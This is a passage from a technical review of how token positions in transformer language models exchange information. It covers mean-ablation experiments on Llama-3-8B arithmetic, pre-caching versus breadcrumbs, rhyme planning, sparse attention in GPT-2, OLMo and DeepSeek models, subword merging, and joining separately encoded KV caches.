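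The arithmetic result is harder to interpret. Llemma did about as well when random vectors replaced all earlier positions in the top tenth of the layers, so it can't have needed their content there. This makes it doubtful that Llemma needs attention in every layer because every token matters to the answer, as Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest. Skipping attention also removes what a position takes from itself, and the later sublayers may rely on that.

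### Late results that other positions rarely use

A position can also be isolated in the other direction, if later positions don't use what it computes. As described earlier, Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B and found this for the second half of the network. They also multiplied the state after each layer by the model's output matrix to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. These predictions began to converge on the final one at about the depth where later positions stopped using what earlier ones computed. The second half of the network seems mainly to refine the probabilities for the next token.

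One reason for this is architectural: a state can affect later positions only through the layers above it. In a 32-layer model, 24 layers can read what a position has computed by layer 8, but only four can read what it has computed by layer 28. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) points out that information can return to the lower layers only through the output token, which carries at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. A result computed in a late layer is therefore of limited use to other positions. But the number of remaining layers falls gradually, so this doesn't explain why the influence drops so sharply near the middle.

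The pattern also appears outside text and in models without a causal mask. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, repeated the layer-skipping test on 26 protein models from seven families, in which the tokens are mostly amino acids. Because many of these models have no causal mask, the researchers skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at others. Skipping late layers usually had little effect on the other positions, and in most families this became clearer in larger models. In the ESM3 family, however, the weakest effects were mainly in the earliest layers.

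### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues found the clearest example of long local phases in arithmetic problems that a model answers without writing out steps. In *All for One* (2025), they gave Llama-3-8B prompts such as "42 + 20 + 15 =" and removed as much communication between positions as they could without spoiling the answers. The model could in principle add 42 and 20 at the position of "20" in the early layers and pass on 62 for the final addition, or it could do all the arithmetic at the last position.

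They first made every position wait. After a chosen number of layers, they replaced the state at each position with an average over many prompts that have the same token at that position but different numbers elsewhere:

$$\tilde{x}_t^{\,l}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,x_t^{\,l}\;\big|\;\text{token at position } t\,\bigr]$$

They call this *context-aware mean ablation*. Suppose, for illustration, that the state at "20" consisted of three numbers: the token's value, a 1 to mark the prompt as an addition, and the running total. In the example prompt, the state would be (20, 1, 62). The first number in the prompts ranges from 0 to 100 and averages 50, so the averaged state would be (20, 1, 70), whatever the first number in this prompt was. Averaging keeps the token's value and the type of problem but erases the running total. If the model needed that total, it would now give wrong answers.

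This procedure doesn't change the state at the first number. The causal mask prevents that position from reading anything except the marker at the start of the prompt, so its state is the same in every prompt in the average. The last position, however, loses any information it has collected about the three numbers.

Mamidanna and colleagues measured the result by *faithfulness*, the share of answers that the restricted model gets right among those the full model gets right. Faithfulness stayed high when they replaced the states after up to 15 layers and collapsed at 16. In the remaining 17 layers, they first allowed every position except the last to read only from itself and from the first token, which had no effect on accuracy. They then allowed the last position to read from the others in only two of these 17 layers, 15 and 16 (counting from 0). With both restrictions in place, faithfulness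 was still 0.995.

So the model doesn't need a running total at the second number. The last position receives all three values within a short span of layers near the middle of the network and adds them. From about layer 24, multiplying that position's state by the output matrix gives the right answer in both the restricted and full models. This similarity is some evidence that the restrictions didn't change the model's normal method. The full model may still compute running totals that it doesn't need.

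Csordás and colleagues obtained a compatible result in Llama 3.1 8B with a different method. They replaced the state at one token and layer with an average state that carried no information about the problem. In a short calculation, every token mattered until about the middle of the network, and later steps of the calculation didn't rely on later layers than earlier steps. In a test with 20 mathematics problems at each level of difficulty, Llama also used its layers to about the same depth for hard problems as for easy ones.

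This may depend on training. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for the later steps. Mamidanna and colleagues note that, in studies of two-step factual questions, models answered the first step in earlier layers and the second in later ones.

### Four waiting methods that failed

Mamidanna and colleagues tried four simpler ways to make the positions wait for 15 layers, and all had a faithfulness of zero:

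- copying the token's embedding directly to layer 15
- averaging over prompts in which the other tokens were random, instead of being arithmetic problems of the same form
- letting each position read only from itself and the first token
- running each token through the first 15 layers alone, with only the start marker before it

Their explanation is that the first two methods produce states unlike any the later layers normally receive. The other two give more natural states but leave out general information about the problem. In the illustration above, "20" processed alone would lack the entry that marks the prompt as an addition. The average over similar prompts supplies this entry because they all share it.

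The first 15 layers are therefore not strictly local, since a token that received no information from its neighbours did not work as well as one that did. Each position needs information about the type of problem it belongs to, but not the values of the other numbers. In an early phase like this, an analyst can't remove the surrounding text, but can replace its influence with a constant for each type of prompt.

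### Word problems and Python code

The same restrictions (15 waiting layers and two exchange layers) gave very different results on other prompts. All figures are for Llama-3-8B.

| Prompt | Accuracy of the full model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 0.995 |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 0.995 |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 0.312 |
| A + B | 96.2% | 0.854 |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 1.000 |
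| Word problem about adding cookies | 99.8% | 0.005 |
| Python code that prints a + b | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The figure for A − B + C may be low simply because the model could hardly do the task. Llama-3.1-8B got 97.7 percent of these problems right, and its faithfulness was 0.967. But the restricted model solved almost none of the word problems and Python examples, even though the full model solved nearly all of them.

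Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that such prompts need additional components for understanding the language or the code. The averages varied only the numbers, so they kept the general effect of the words but erased any information one position had picked up about a number elsewhere. In the Python prompt, the program sets "a" to the first number and later prints "a + b". If the second "a" picks up that number in an early layer and the last position reads it from there, the waiting phase erases a number needed for the answer. The last position may also need more than two layers to read from the others, or the other positions may need to keep reading from each other after layer 15. A single score for all the restrictions together doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

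The exchange also took more layers in older models. For Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, the best compromise was nine layers of waiting followed by seven or eight of exchange, but faithfulness on A + B was still only 0.62 and 0.65. The method currently needs a tokenizer that gives each number a single token, so it can't be used with the Qwen and Gemma models.

### Preparing information for later positions

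Even when a position computes alone, part of its work may serve later positions. Each position's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of these losses. A change that makes position 5 slightly worse at predicting token 6 can therefore still reduce the sum if positions 6 to 60 read something useful from position 5.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for why earlier positions contain information useful to later ones. In *pre-caching*, a position computes something for later positions to use, even though its own prediction doesn't need it. In *breadcrumbs*, a position computes only what helps its own prediction, and this happens to help later positions too.

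To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained *myopic* models, in which the loss at one position can't adjust the computation at earlier positions. Later positions still learn what to read from the earlier ones. The *myopia gap* is the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one. The losses for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters were as follows:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
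| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12. Access to earlier text lowered the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, which is 94 percent as much. Nearly all the benefit of earlier positions therefore came without any preparation for later ones. Wu and colleagues also trained a model only to predict the next token at each position, while it read past states from the frozen ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later positions does little to worsen GPT-2's prediction at the current one.

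Transformers can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it. In a synthetic task, the correct output was sometimes the sum of a sine function over ten earlier inputs. A two-layer transformer did well only if each position computed its own sine value in advance, even though that value was irrelevant to the position's own output. When the correct output was such a sum 30 percent of the time, the ordinary model had an error of 0.003 and the myopic model had an error of 1.03. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

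The myopia gap also grew with model size in the Pythia family, from 70 million parameters up to 2.8 billion, the largest model tested. This suggests that larger models prepare more for later tokens. But Wu and colleagues started these runs from models that had already had ordinary training, so part of the larger gap may come from having to undo what the larger models had already learned.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for ordinary ones. Its myopic training is stricter, though, because it also stops the loss at a later position from adjusting the key and value matrices that position uses to read earlier states. Some of the 0.76 gap may therefore come from later positions reading earlier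 states poorly, rather than from a lack of preparation at earlier positions.

A third explanation is *circuit sharing*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at position 40 may also run at position 5, where it serves no purpose. Finding unused information at a position therefore does not by itself show that the model put it there for later use.

Rofin and colleagues studied what pre-caching is for by removing individual features from Gemma 2 2B and comparing the effect on the next prediction with the effect on all later ones. The features with the most extreme ratios between these effects, in either direction, were disproportionately related to code and other formal text. In the story models, myopic training hardly affected the representation of grammar. Such a difference between code and grammar would fit the restricted Llama model's failure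 on Python, but no experiment has connected the two.

### The cost of doing both jobs at once

In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) propose that predicting the next token and storing information for later positions compete for the same vector. They inserted an extra position after every token and made the prediction there, so the original positions only had to store information. They discarded each extra position's keys and values after 64 tokens. These changes lowered the loss from 3.107 to 3.065 in a model with 53 million parameters and from 2.458 to 2.390 in one with 1.7 billion.

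The improvement grows with model size, from 0.042 to 0.068, but not because the two jobs are separated. Monea and colleagues also trained a control with the same extra computation, in which the added position did both jobs. Separation improved the loss over this control by 0.019 to 0.021 at every size, and the extra computation accounted for the rest. The competition seems to be real but small, and about the same in the largest model as in the smallest. It is also close to the 0.02 that Wu and colleagues found, though the two experiments measure it differently.

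### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets are useful for studying preparation because the end of the first line restricts a word that comes much later. Ma and Rui (2026) studied models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families in *Where's the Plan?*. In the larger models, a simple classifier could often predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

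They then replaced the state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 percent of the new lines switched to the other rhyme, though this estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts and its 95 percent interval runs from 48 to 78 percent. In every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, almost none switched, even though the information was present at the line break. These models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and replacing the state at that word did change the rhyme.

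*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) traced how Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters complete couplets. The larger models write most of the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, they attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme. Changing the stored rhyme changed the final word fairly often in the larger models, but the words leading up to it didn't fit the new rhyme any better. Earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the paper describes, found that the planned word did shape the rest of the line.

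A simpler kind of planning can happen at one position. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 already represents "accountant" and uses it to choose "an" instead of "a" as the next token. Because the model uses the planned word immediately, this kind of planning doesn't require any coupling with later positions.

How far ahead a model's states are informative also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found this by measuring the statistical dependence between compressed versions of the states. It also found that predictions draw most on the last layers and recent positions, while earlier stretches of text remain informative. These are average correlations, so they can't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs.

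### Strong coupling in a few layers

In the arithmetic example, changing any of the three numbers changes the answer, even though each position can work without the values of the other numbers for 30 of the 32 layers. An average over all layers would therefore make the coupling look weak. When Mamidanna and colleagues left the full model intact except for the last position's reading in layer 15, performance dropped sharply on every arithmetic task.

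The coupling between positions is strong but brief, and a few heads carry out most of this exchange. The restricted model still got 95.5 percent of the A + B + C problems right with only the five most important of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16. Three of those five heads read mainly from one number each.

In Simon's building, heat leaks through the walls all the time, but slowly enough that each room reaches an even temperature before the building does. The positions in Llama are instead almost isolated, except for a brief period when information moves freely between them. An analyst can study each position separately before and after that period, but has to know when it occurs and what information moves.

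For these prompts, the state at a number's position after the averaging depends only on the number and the form of the prompt, so one value between 0 and 100 can replace the whole vector. This is aggregation in Simon and Ando's sense, at single token positions. It works without the weak coupling their theorem assumes, because the later computation needs only that one value.

The timing of the exchange varies with the task and the model, so it has to be measured by experiment. Llama-3-8B can complete the exchange in layers 15 and 16 for simple sums, while the models that named capitals kept taking in information from other positions until somewhere between layers 20 and 25. Mistral had almost no local phase at the end when it answered questions about a paragraph. A model that writes a long answer also repeats the exchange for every token, so the positions that matter may change from one word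 to the next.

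## How few attention connections a model needs

In the arithmetic experiment, five attention heads in two layers were enough to bring three numbers together, but the same restrictions failed on word problems and Python code. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B to predict ordinary text about as well as before with as few attention connections as possible. On average, the retrained GPT-2 used 0.22 percent of its connections and OLMo-7B used 0.44 percent.

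### Gates on the connections

Draye and colleagues put a gate on every connection in every head. The gate $A_{ij}$ is 1 if position $i$ may read from position $j$ and 0 if not. The model draws it at random, with a probability that depends on the query and the key:

$$A_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}\bigl(\sigma(q_i^{\top}k_j)\bigr),\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,v_j$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A dot product of 3 opens the gate 95 percent of the time, and one of −5 opens it 0.7 percent of the time. The gates use the model's existing queries and keys, so retraining can start from the original weights.

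Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of open gates, which training then minimises while holding the prediction loss near a target $\tau$:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{l}\mathbb{E}\,|A_l|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{loss}\le\tau$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $|A_l|$ for the number of open gates in layer $l$. In practice, the training objective is the number of open gates plus $\lambda(\text{loss}-\tau)$. When the loss is above the target $\tau$, $\lambda$ rises and training puts more weight on reducing the loss. When the loss is below $\tau$, $\lambda$ falls and more gates close, so nobody has to decide in advance how many connections to keep.

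The target losses were slightly higher than the original losses, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo. These increases raise perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 2 and 4 percent. Both sparse models ended within 0.01 of their targets, so they predict text slightly less well than the originals. On a range of standard benchmarks, the sparse OLMo scored close to the original.

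Unlike an attention knockout, a closed gate acts after the softmax, so the blocked weight doesn't move to other positions. A head can therefore do nothing by closing all its gates, and doesn't need an attention sink. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token dropped to almost zero from layer 5 onward (counting from 0), while in the original it stayed high through the later layers. This fits the explanation that sinks allow heads to stay inactive.

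However, the softmax still includes the scores of closed positions, so they can affect the result through the key channel even though they can't send any content. Suppose a head can read from two positions, both with a scaled score of 2, and only the first gate is open. The first position gets a weight of 0.50. If the closed position's score falls to 0, the first position's weight rises to 0.88. The percentages count only the connections that carry content.

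### From percentages to counts

The number of possible connections grows with the square of the input length, so the same percentage amounts to many more connections in a long text than in a short one. Draye and colleagues used inputs of 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. They don't say whether their percentages refer to all pairs of positions or only to those the causal mask allows. The table assumes the latter and includes each position's connection to itself. If the percentages refer to all pairs, the numbers in the last three rows roughly double.

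| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the whole model | 144 | 1,024 |
| Input length in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Possible connections per head | 2,080 | 131,328 |
| Open connections per head | about 5 | about 578 |
| Open connections per position, over all heads | about 10 | about 1,156 |
| Open connections per pair of positions, over all heads | 0.32 | 4.5 |

A typical head in the sparse GPT-2 has about five open connections for the whole input. Each position receives content through about ten connections in total, out of an average of 4,680 possible ones. That averages 0.32 open connections per pair of positions, so at least two thirds of the pairs have no direct connection.

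OLMo's percentage is only twice as large, but each of its positions has over 1,000 open connections, enough to read directly from every earlier position through four or five heads. So the OLMo result shows that each head needs few connections, but a token position may still read from many others. Neither result shows that the coupling is weak, since each remaining connection may be strong.

In a preliminary test with longer inputs, Draye and colleagues trained a dense and a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B on the same 5 billion tokens, with a context window of 8,192 tokens. The sparse version used about 0.4 percent of its connections. On two tests of finding a fact in a long text, it scored 0.919 and 0.922, compared with 0.918 and 0.925 for the dense version. If the percentage applies to inputs of the full length, each head reads from about 16 positions on average when it updates a position,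 compared with 0.07 in GPT-2.

### Smaller circuits

Fewer connections make a model's answers easier to trace. Draye and colleagues used activation patching to rank each model's heads and connections by their effect on an answer. They counted how many top-ranked ones were needed to reproduce 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer. When continuing a repeated string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to reach that level and the sparse version needed 9. Across other tasks, including the indirect-object sentences and completing function descriptions in code, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

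One example is the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which GPT-2 completes with "small". In the sparse version, five connections accounted for 80 percent of the effect of "large" on this prediction. All five ran directly from the position of "large" to the last position. In the original model, it took more than forty heads to account for the same share.

The largest of these ratios may exaggerate the difference. The ranking comes from patching one component at a time, so a component with a backup gets a low score, as either mention of the red box does in the knockout example. If the original model has more backups, its ranking would be less accurate, and the method would use more components than necessary to reach 90 percent.

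Sparse attention also seems to hurt a model's performance less than setting most of its weights to zero. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, report that sparse weights also lead to much smaller circuits but generally make the model worse at its tasks. Models with sparse weights are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

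### Whether the original model was already sparse

Draye and colleagues suggest that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant. Barez and colleagues, who include Draye, write that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. But retraining changes the weights, so it shows only that a sparse solution with almost the same loss exists. The original model may have used a different and much denser solution.

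Draye and colleagues trained two small models to add two-digit numbers. Each has four layers with one head per layer, and both can predict the sums correctly. The first was trained normally, and its attention spreads information about every digit across all positions. The second was trained with a penalty on open gates. In its first layer, each digit of the answer reads from the digits in the matching column, and in the second layer it reads the carry if there is one. This is the method children learn at school. The first model's attention patterns give no sign that it uses the same method, so the second model may not show how the first one works. The two models were trained separately, so comparing them doesn't show how a penalty would change a model that had already learned to add.

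Draye and colleagues compared GPT-2 before and after retraining. On two tasks, 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same in both versions. However, only 5 to 10 percent of the connections in the sparse version were also among the strongest in the same head of the original, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. Retraining therefore did much more than remove the weakest connections, and Draye and colleagues conclude that the model reorganised its computation.

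They also note that limiting a trained model to a fixed number of connections per query, without retraining, breaks its performance. This suggests that the original model relied on many of the connections that the sparse version lacks. As with knockouts, though, some of the damage may occur because later layers receive states unlike those in training.

### One earlier token per layer

Draye and colleagues let training choose which connections to keep. Babariya (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, instead limited how far back each position could read. The six-layer model had about 10 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in a small collection of Shakespeare's text. In every layer, a position could read only from itself and the $k$ characters immediately before it.

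| Earlier characters readable per layer ($k$) | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.491 |
| 1 | 1.570 |
| 4 | 1.517 |
| 16 | 1.532 |
| 64 | 1.563 |

With $k=0$, the model can learn little more than which character tends to follow which. Its loss was 2.491, the same as when attention was replaced with a component of the same size that processed each position separately. Access to one earlier character per layer lowered the loss by 0.92, and wider windows lowered it little further. A model with the same design and unrestricted attention reached 1.580.

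When each position can attend only one character back, information can still move one position further in each layer, so after six layers the last position can have information about the current character and the six before it. The experiment therefore shows that a chain of short connections can largely replace long ones, at least where the next character depends mainly on the last few.

This experiment is weak evidence about larger models. Babariya had removed the residual connection around the feed-forward sublayer, because the experiment was part of a study of what such connections do, and did not test different windows on the intact model. Training lasted only 3,000 steps, and earlier runs of the altered design with full attention had given very different losses on other hardware, for unknown reasons. Babariya leaves open whether the sharp drop between $k=0$ and $k=1$ would appear in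 a model with 124 million parameters.

Fixed windows can also fail on long texts, even when they are much wider. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a 9-billion-parameter model in which every second layer could attend only within a window of 4,096 tokens. After further training, this model scored 44.9 on RULER, a set of long-text tests, with inputs of 128,000 tokens, compared with 75.3 for the original model.

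### Selecting tokens in deployed models

Some widely used models learn which earlier tokens to read, mainly to reduce the cost of long inputs. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2025) released V3.2-Exp, its first model with this kind of sparse attention, in September 2025. As *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains, each layer has a small additional component, the *indexer*, that gives every earlier token $s$ a score for the current token $t$:

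$$I_{t,s}=\sum_{h} w_{t,h}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(q_{t,h}\cdot k_s\bigr)$$

The indexer has its own queries and keys, smaller than those of the main attention. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the weights $w_{t,h}$ determine how much each indexer head counts. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and the main attention heads read only from those. Near the end of a 128,000-token input, the selected tokens are 1.6 percent of the earlier tokens.

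DeepSeek added the indexer to V3.1-Terminus, an existing model with dense attention. It first trained only the indexer, to predict the main attention weights summed over all heads. It then switched to sparse attention and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens.

The sparse model performed about as well as the dense one on standard benchmarks, for both short and long tasks. The two had similar ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from different models. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts, the sparse model scored four points higher. However, it had also received much more training, which may have made up for some harm from the missing connections.

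*GLM-5* reports a comparison that involved far less additional training. Its developers trained their dense base model on 20 billion tokens to adapt it to the same kind of sparse attention, then tested both versions on inputs of 128,000 tokens.

| Test | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Finding planted facts, several queries | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding planted facts, several values | 95.5 | 97.0 |
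| SQuAD (questions about a paragraph) | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 66.3 | 63.0 |

The two versions also matched each other in training loss and on benchmarks when the developers fine-tuned them on the same data. The report calls the method "lossless by construction" because the indexer can still select any earlier token. But a layer that reads only 2,048 tokens gets no content from the rest, and the lower HotpotQA score suggests that this may sometimes hurt performance.

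These models are much less sparse than the ones Draye and colleagues trained. Each head reads from up to 2,048 positions for every query, compared with an average of about one in the sparse OLMo, although these models' inputs are much longer. DeepSeek chose 2,048 in advance, so a smaller number might also work. On inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the selection leaves out no positions. V3.2's success is therefore not evidence that positions within a few pages of text are sparsely coupled.

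### Sparse selection without changing the model

The indexer can also be used to test whether a dense model needed all its connections. *GLM-5* reports such a test on a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash. The developers first trained only the indexer for 1,000 steps, keeping the original weights fixed, and then trained the indexer and the model together on 150 billion tokens. The table gives the RULER scores at each stage.

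| Version | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original, dense attention | 92.96 | 79.21 |
| Sparse, only the indexer trained | 90.09 | 71.35 |
| Sparse, whole model trained | 93.45 | 78.86 |

The middle row is better evidence about the original model than any result from full retraining, because the model's weights were unchanged. The model still kept 97 percent of its score at 32,000 tokens and 90 percent at 128,000. So on these tests, the original model could do without most of its connections, as long as something selected the right ones to keep.

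The loss of almost 8 points at 128,000 tokens shows that some of the missing connections mattered, either because the model needed more tokens than the limit allowed or because the indexer picked the wrong ones. Training the whole model recovered nearly all of this loss, so a fully retrained model can do well even if the original depended on the missing connections. *GLM-5* also argues that V3.2-Exp's results prove that 90 percent of attention entries in long texts are redundant, but V3.2-Exp had been retrained, so its results can't prove this about the dense model it came from.

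### Tokens that the indexer leaves out

A token outside the selection sends no content to the current position in that layer. A small change in its score that leaves it outside the top 2,048 has exactly zero effect on the layer's output at that position. But if a different word at the same place scores high enough to be selected, it may change the answer. A measure of coupling based on derivatives would miss this, as in the earlier example where softmax greatly amplified a large change in score.

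The indexer is also not sparse. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that it has to score every preceding token in every layer, so its total computation still grows with the square of the input length. An analyst can ignore the unselected tokens only after the indexer has scored them against the current token.

Different layers can also select different tokens. V3.2 has 61 layers, so a position could in principle read directly from almost 125,000 others. But neighbouring layers probably select similar tokens, since *IndexCache* speeds up the model by reusing one layer's selection in others. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a model DeepSeek released that September, also describes reusing selections across layers.

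### Selection and compression in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek's V4 models, first released in April 2026, accept up to a million tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), they combine two kinds of attention layer. The first compresses the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, with some overlap between neighbouring groups. An indexer then selects 512 entries in the smaller model, V4-Flash, or 1,024 in the larger V4-Pro. A million tokens give 250,000 entries, so V4-Flash reads about 0.2 percent of them and V4-Pro about 0.4 percent.

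The second kind compresses every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, about 7,800 for a million tokens. Both kinds also read the most recent 128 tokens without compression. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in V4-Flash, 21 layers select entries and 20 read the heavily compressed ones. Two other layers read only the recent tokens.

On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts, the base versions of V4-Flash and V4-Pro scored 44.7 and 51.5, compared with 40.2 for V3.2. These scores show that models with very sparse attention can handle long texts well, but they don't isolate the effect of sparsity, because V3.2 already had sparse attention and the V4 models also differ from it in size, training data and several other parts of the design. DeepSeek also trained the V4 models with dense attention before switching to sparse attention, for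 a trillion tokens in the case of V4-Flash.

The heavily compressed layers save computation by aggregating tokens instead of selecting them. Each entry is a learned weighted sum that replaces the keys and values of a span of 128 neighbouring tokens, and in these layers more distant positions can attend to the span only through that sum. The spans have a fixed length, so a boundary can fall in the middle of a sentence or a word.

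## Stretches of text as blocks

Spans that follow the structure of the text, such as words, sentences or retrieved passages, might make better blocks than DeepSeek-V4's fixed spans of 128 tokens.

### Merging the pieces of a word

Tokenizers break less common words into pieces that often mean nothing on their own. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Under the causal mask, only the last piece can attend to all the others, so the model has to assemble the word there.

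Some heads specialise in combining the pieces of a word. Ferrando and Voita call a head a *subword merging head* if it moves content from earlier pieces of a word to later ones and doesn't simply read the previous token. In Llama 2-7B, these heads were important at the later pieces of words and unimportant elsewhere. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes such a head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, which moves information from the earlier tokens of a word to the last one.

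Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured how strongly the pieces of a split word interact in Llama 2-7B. They took 8,933 English words that are single tokens in the vocabulary, split them artificially, and compared the model's state at the last piece with its state for the intact word. They used the similarity of the two states at layer 30 of 32 as a score for how well the model had rebuilt the word. Splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" scores 0.91, while splitting "error" into "err" and "or" scores 0.48.

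"Poor" and "error" both end in the piece "or", so the difference must come from what attention brings in from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at "or" in layer 1 (counting from 0) from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and the final state moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 pairs of this kind, the replacement closed 53 percent of the gap to a successful run.

They then tried the same replacement on ordinary two-word sequences with the same last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed 6 percent of the gap, compared with 51 percent for split words on the same measure. By this test, the pieces of a word are about eight times as strongly coupled in layer 1 as two neighbouring words are. Simon's building shows the same pattern, with a ratio of at least 50. The comparison may exaggerate the difference if many of the first words differ as little in meaning as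 "the" and "a".

When two words share their first piece, as "folder" and "food" do when split after "fo", swapping the attention output closes 1 percent of the gap, while swapping the feed-forward output closes 53 percent. So attention supplies information about the first piece, and the feed-forward sublayer at the last piece combines it with the information already there.

In longer words, some of the information travels through the pieces in between. Most of the information reaches the last piece by layer 2 in two-piece words and by layer 6 in six-piece words. Disturbing all the middle pieces at once lowered the score by up to 9 percent in three-piece words and 21 percent in five-piece words. For five-piece words, this drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from disturbing each piece separately, so when one piece is disturbed, the others partly compensate.

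Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. The merging took 1 to 5 layers in models that encode positions by rotating the queries and keys, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a vector for each absolute position. They could test only words that also exist as a single token, so it remains unproven whether rare words and names, which have no such token, go through the same steps.

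### One vector for a whole word

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found that the strong coupling inside a word fades after the early layers. In Llama 2-7B, across 5,571 two-token words, the second token attends strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, after which the weight falls by up to 90 percent. Single-token words attend to the token before them less strongly than this in the early layers, but more strongly in later ones.

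The cubicles in a room of Simon's building keep exchanging heat, whereas a word's tokens interact strongly for a few layers, and then the last token attends little to the others. A transformer may have too few layers for its blocks to settle, but this is also less of a concern because a word in Llama 2 seems to settle with most of the layers still to come.

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the last token's state represents the whole word by inserting that state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. Llama 2 wrote the right word in 64 percent of cases when given states from layers 5 to 7, although it had never received such a vector as an input. For 23 percent of the words, no layer's state produced the right word.

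They then replaced the pieces of a word with one new token. They converted the merged state into an input embedding and an output entry, and trained a small correction to both while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

| Text | Original model | One new token per word | New token made by averaging the pieces' embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 51.9% | 47.3% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 51.1% | 47.9% |
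| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

The figures are the share of tokens the model predicted correctly. The new tokens shortened the texts by 10.5 to 14.5 percent with almost no loss of accuracy.

This is aggregation in Simon and Ando's sense, but a modest kind, because the replacement has as many entries as each vector it replaces. It also works only for words that the model can assemble, since Kaplan and colleagues left out those they could not decode. The last column shows that an average of the pieces describes a word poorly, so the summary has to come from the model's own merging.

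Names that consist of several words seem to form units too. Feucht and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify nearby tokens from a state in Llama 2-7B. At the last token of a name or multi-token word, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the classifiers quickly lost the ability to identify the current and preceding tokens in the early layers. This did not happen at "Star" or at most other tokens. They call this effect *erasure*, but the information is probably still there in a form that a linear classifier cannot find, given the theorem that different prompts almost surely give different states.

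### Joining passages encoded separately

Many systems answer questions by retrieving passages and putting them in the prompt before the question. The same passage may appear in thousands of prompts, so storing and reusing its KV cache would save computation. If the passage comes first in the prompt, the stored cache is exactly right, because the causal mask prevents later text from affecting it. For any later passage, the stored cache lacks any information the passage's tokens would have received by attending to the text before it.

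Computing a key-value cache for each passage separately and then joining the caches removes all attention between passages, in every head and layer. Tokens in the question and answer can still attend to every passage, so this directly tests whether the passages are weakly coupled to each other.

*CacheBlend* (Yao, Ray and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one passage contains Lionel Messi's career statistics, another contains Cristiano Ronaldo's, and the question is how many more World Cup goals Messi scored than Ronaldo. The model answered correctly when it processed the whole prompt normally, but rambled when it used the joined caches. Unlike looking up one number, comparing two requires the model to combine facts from both passages.

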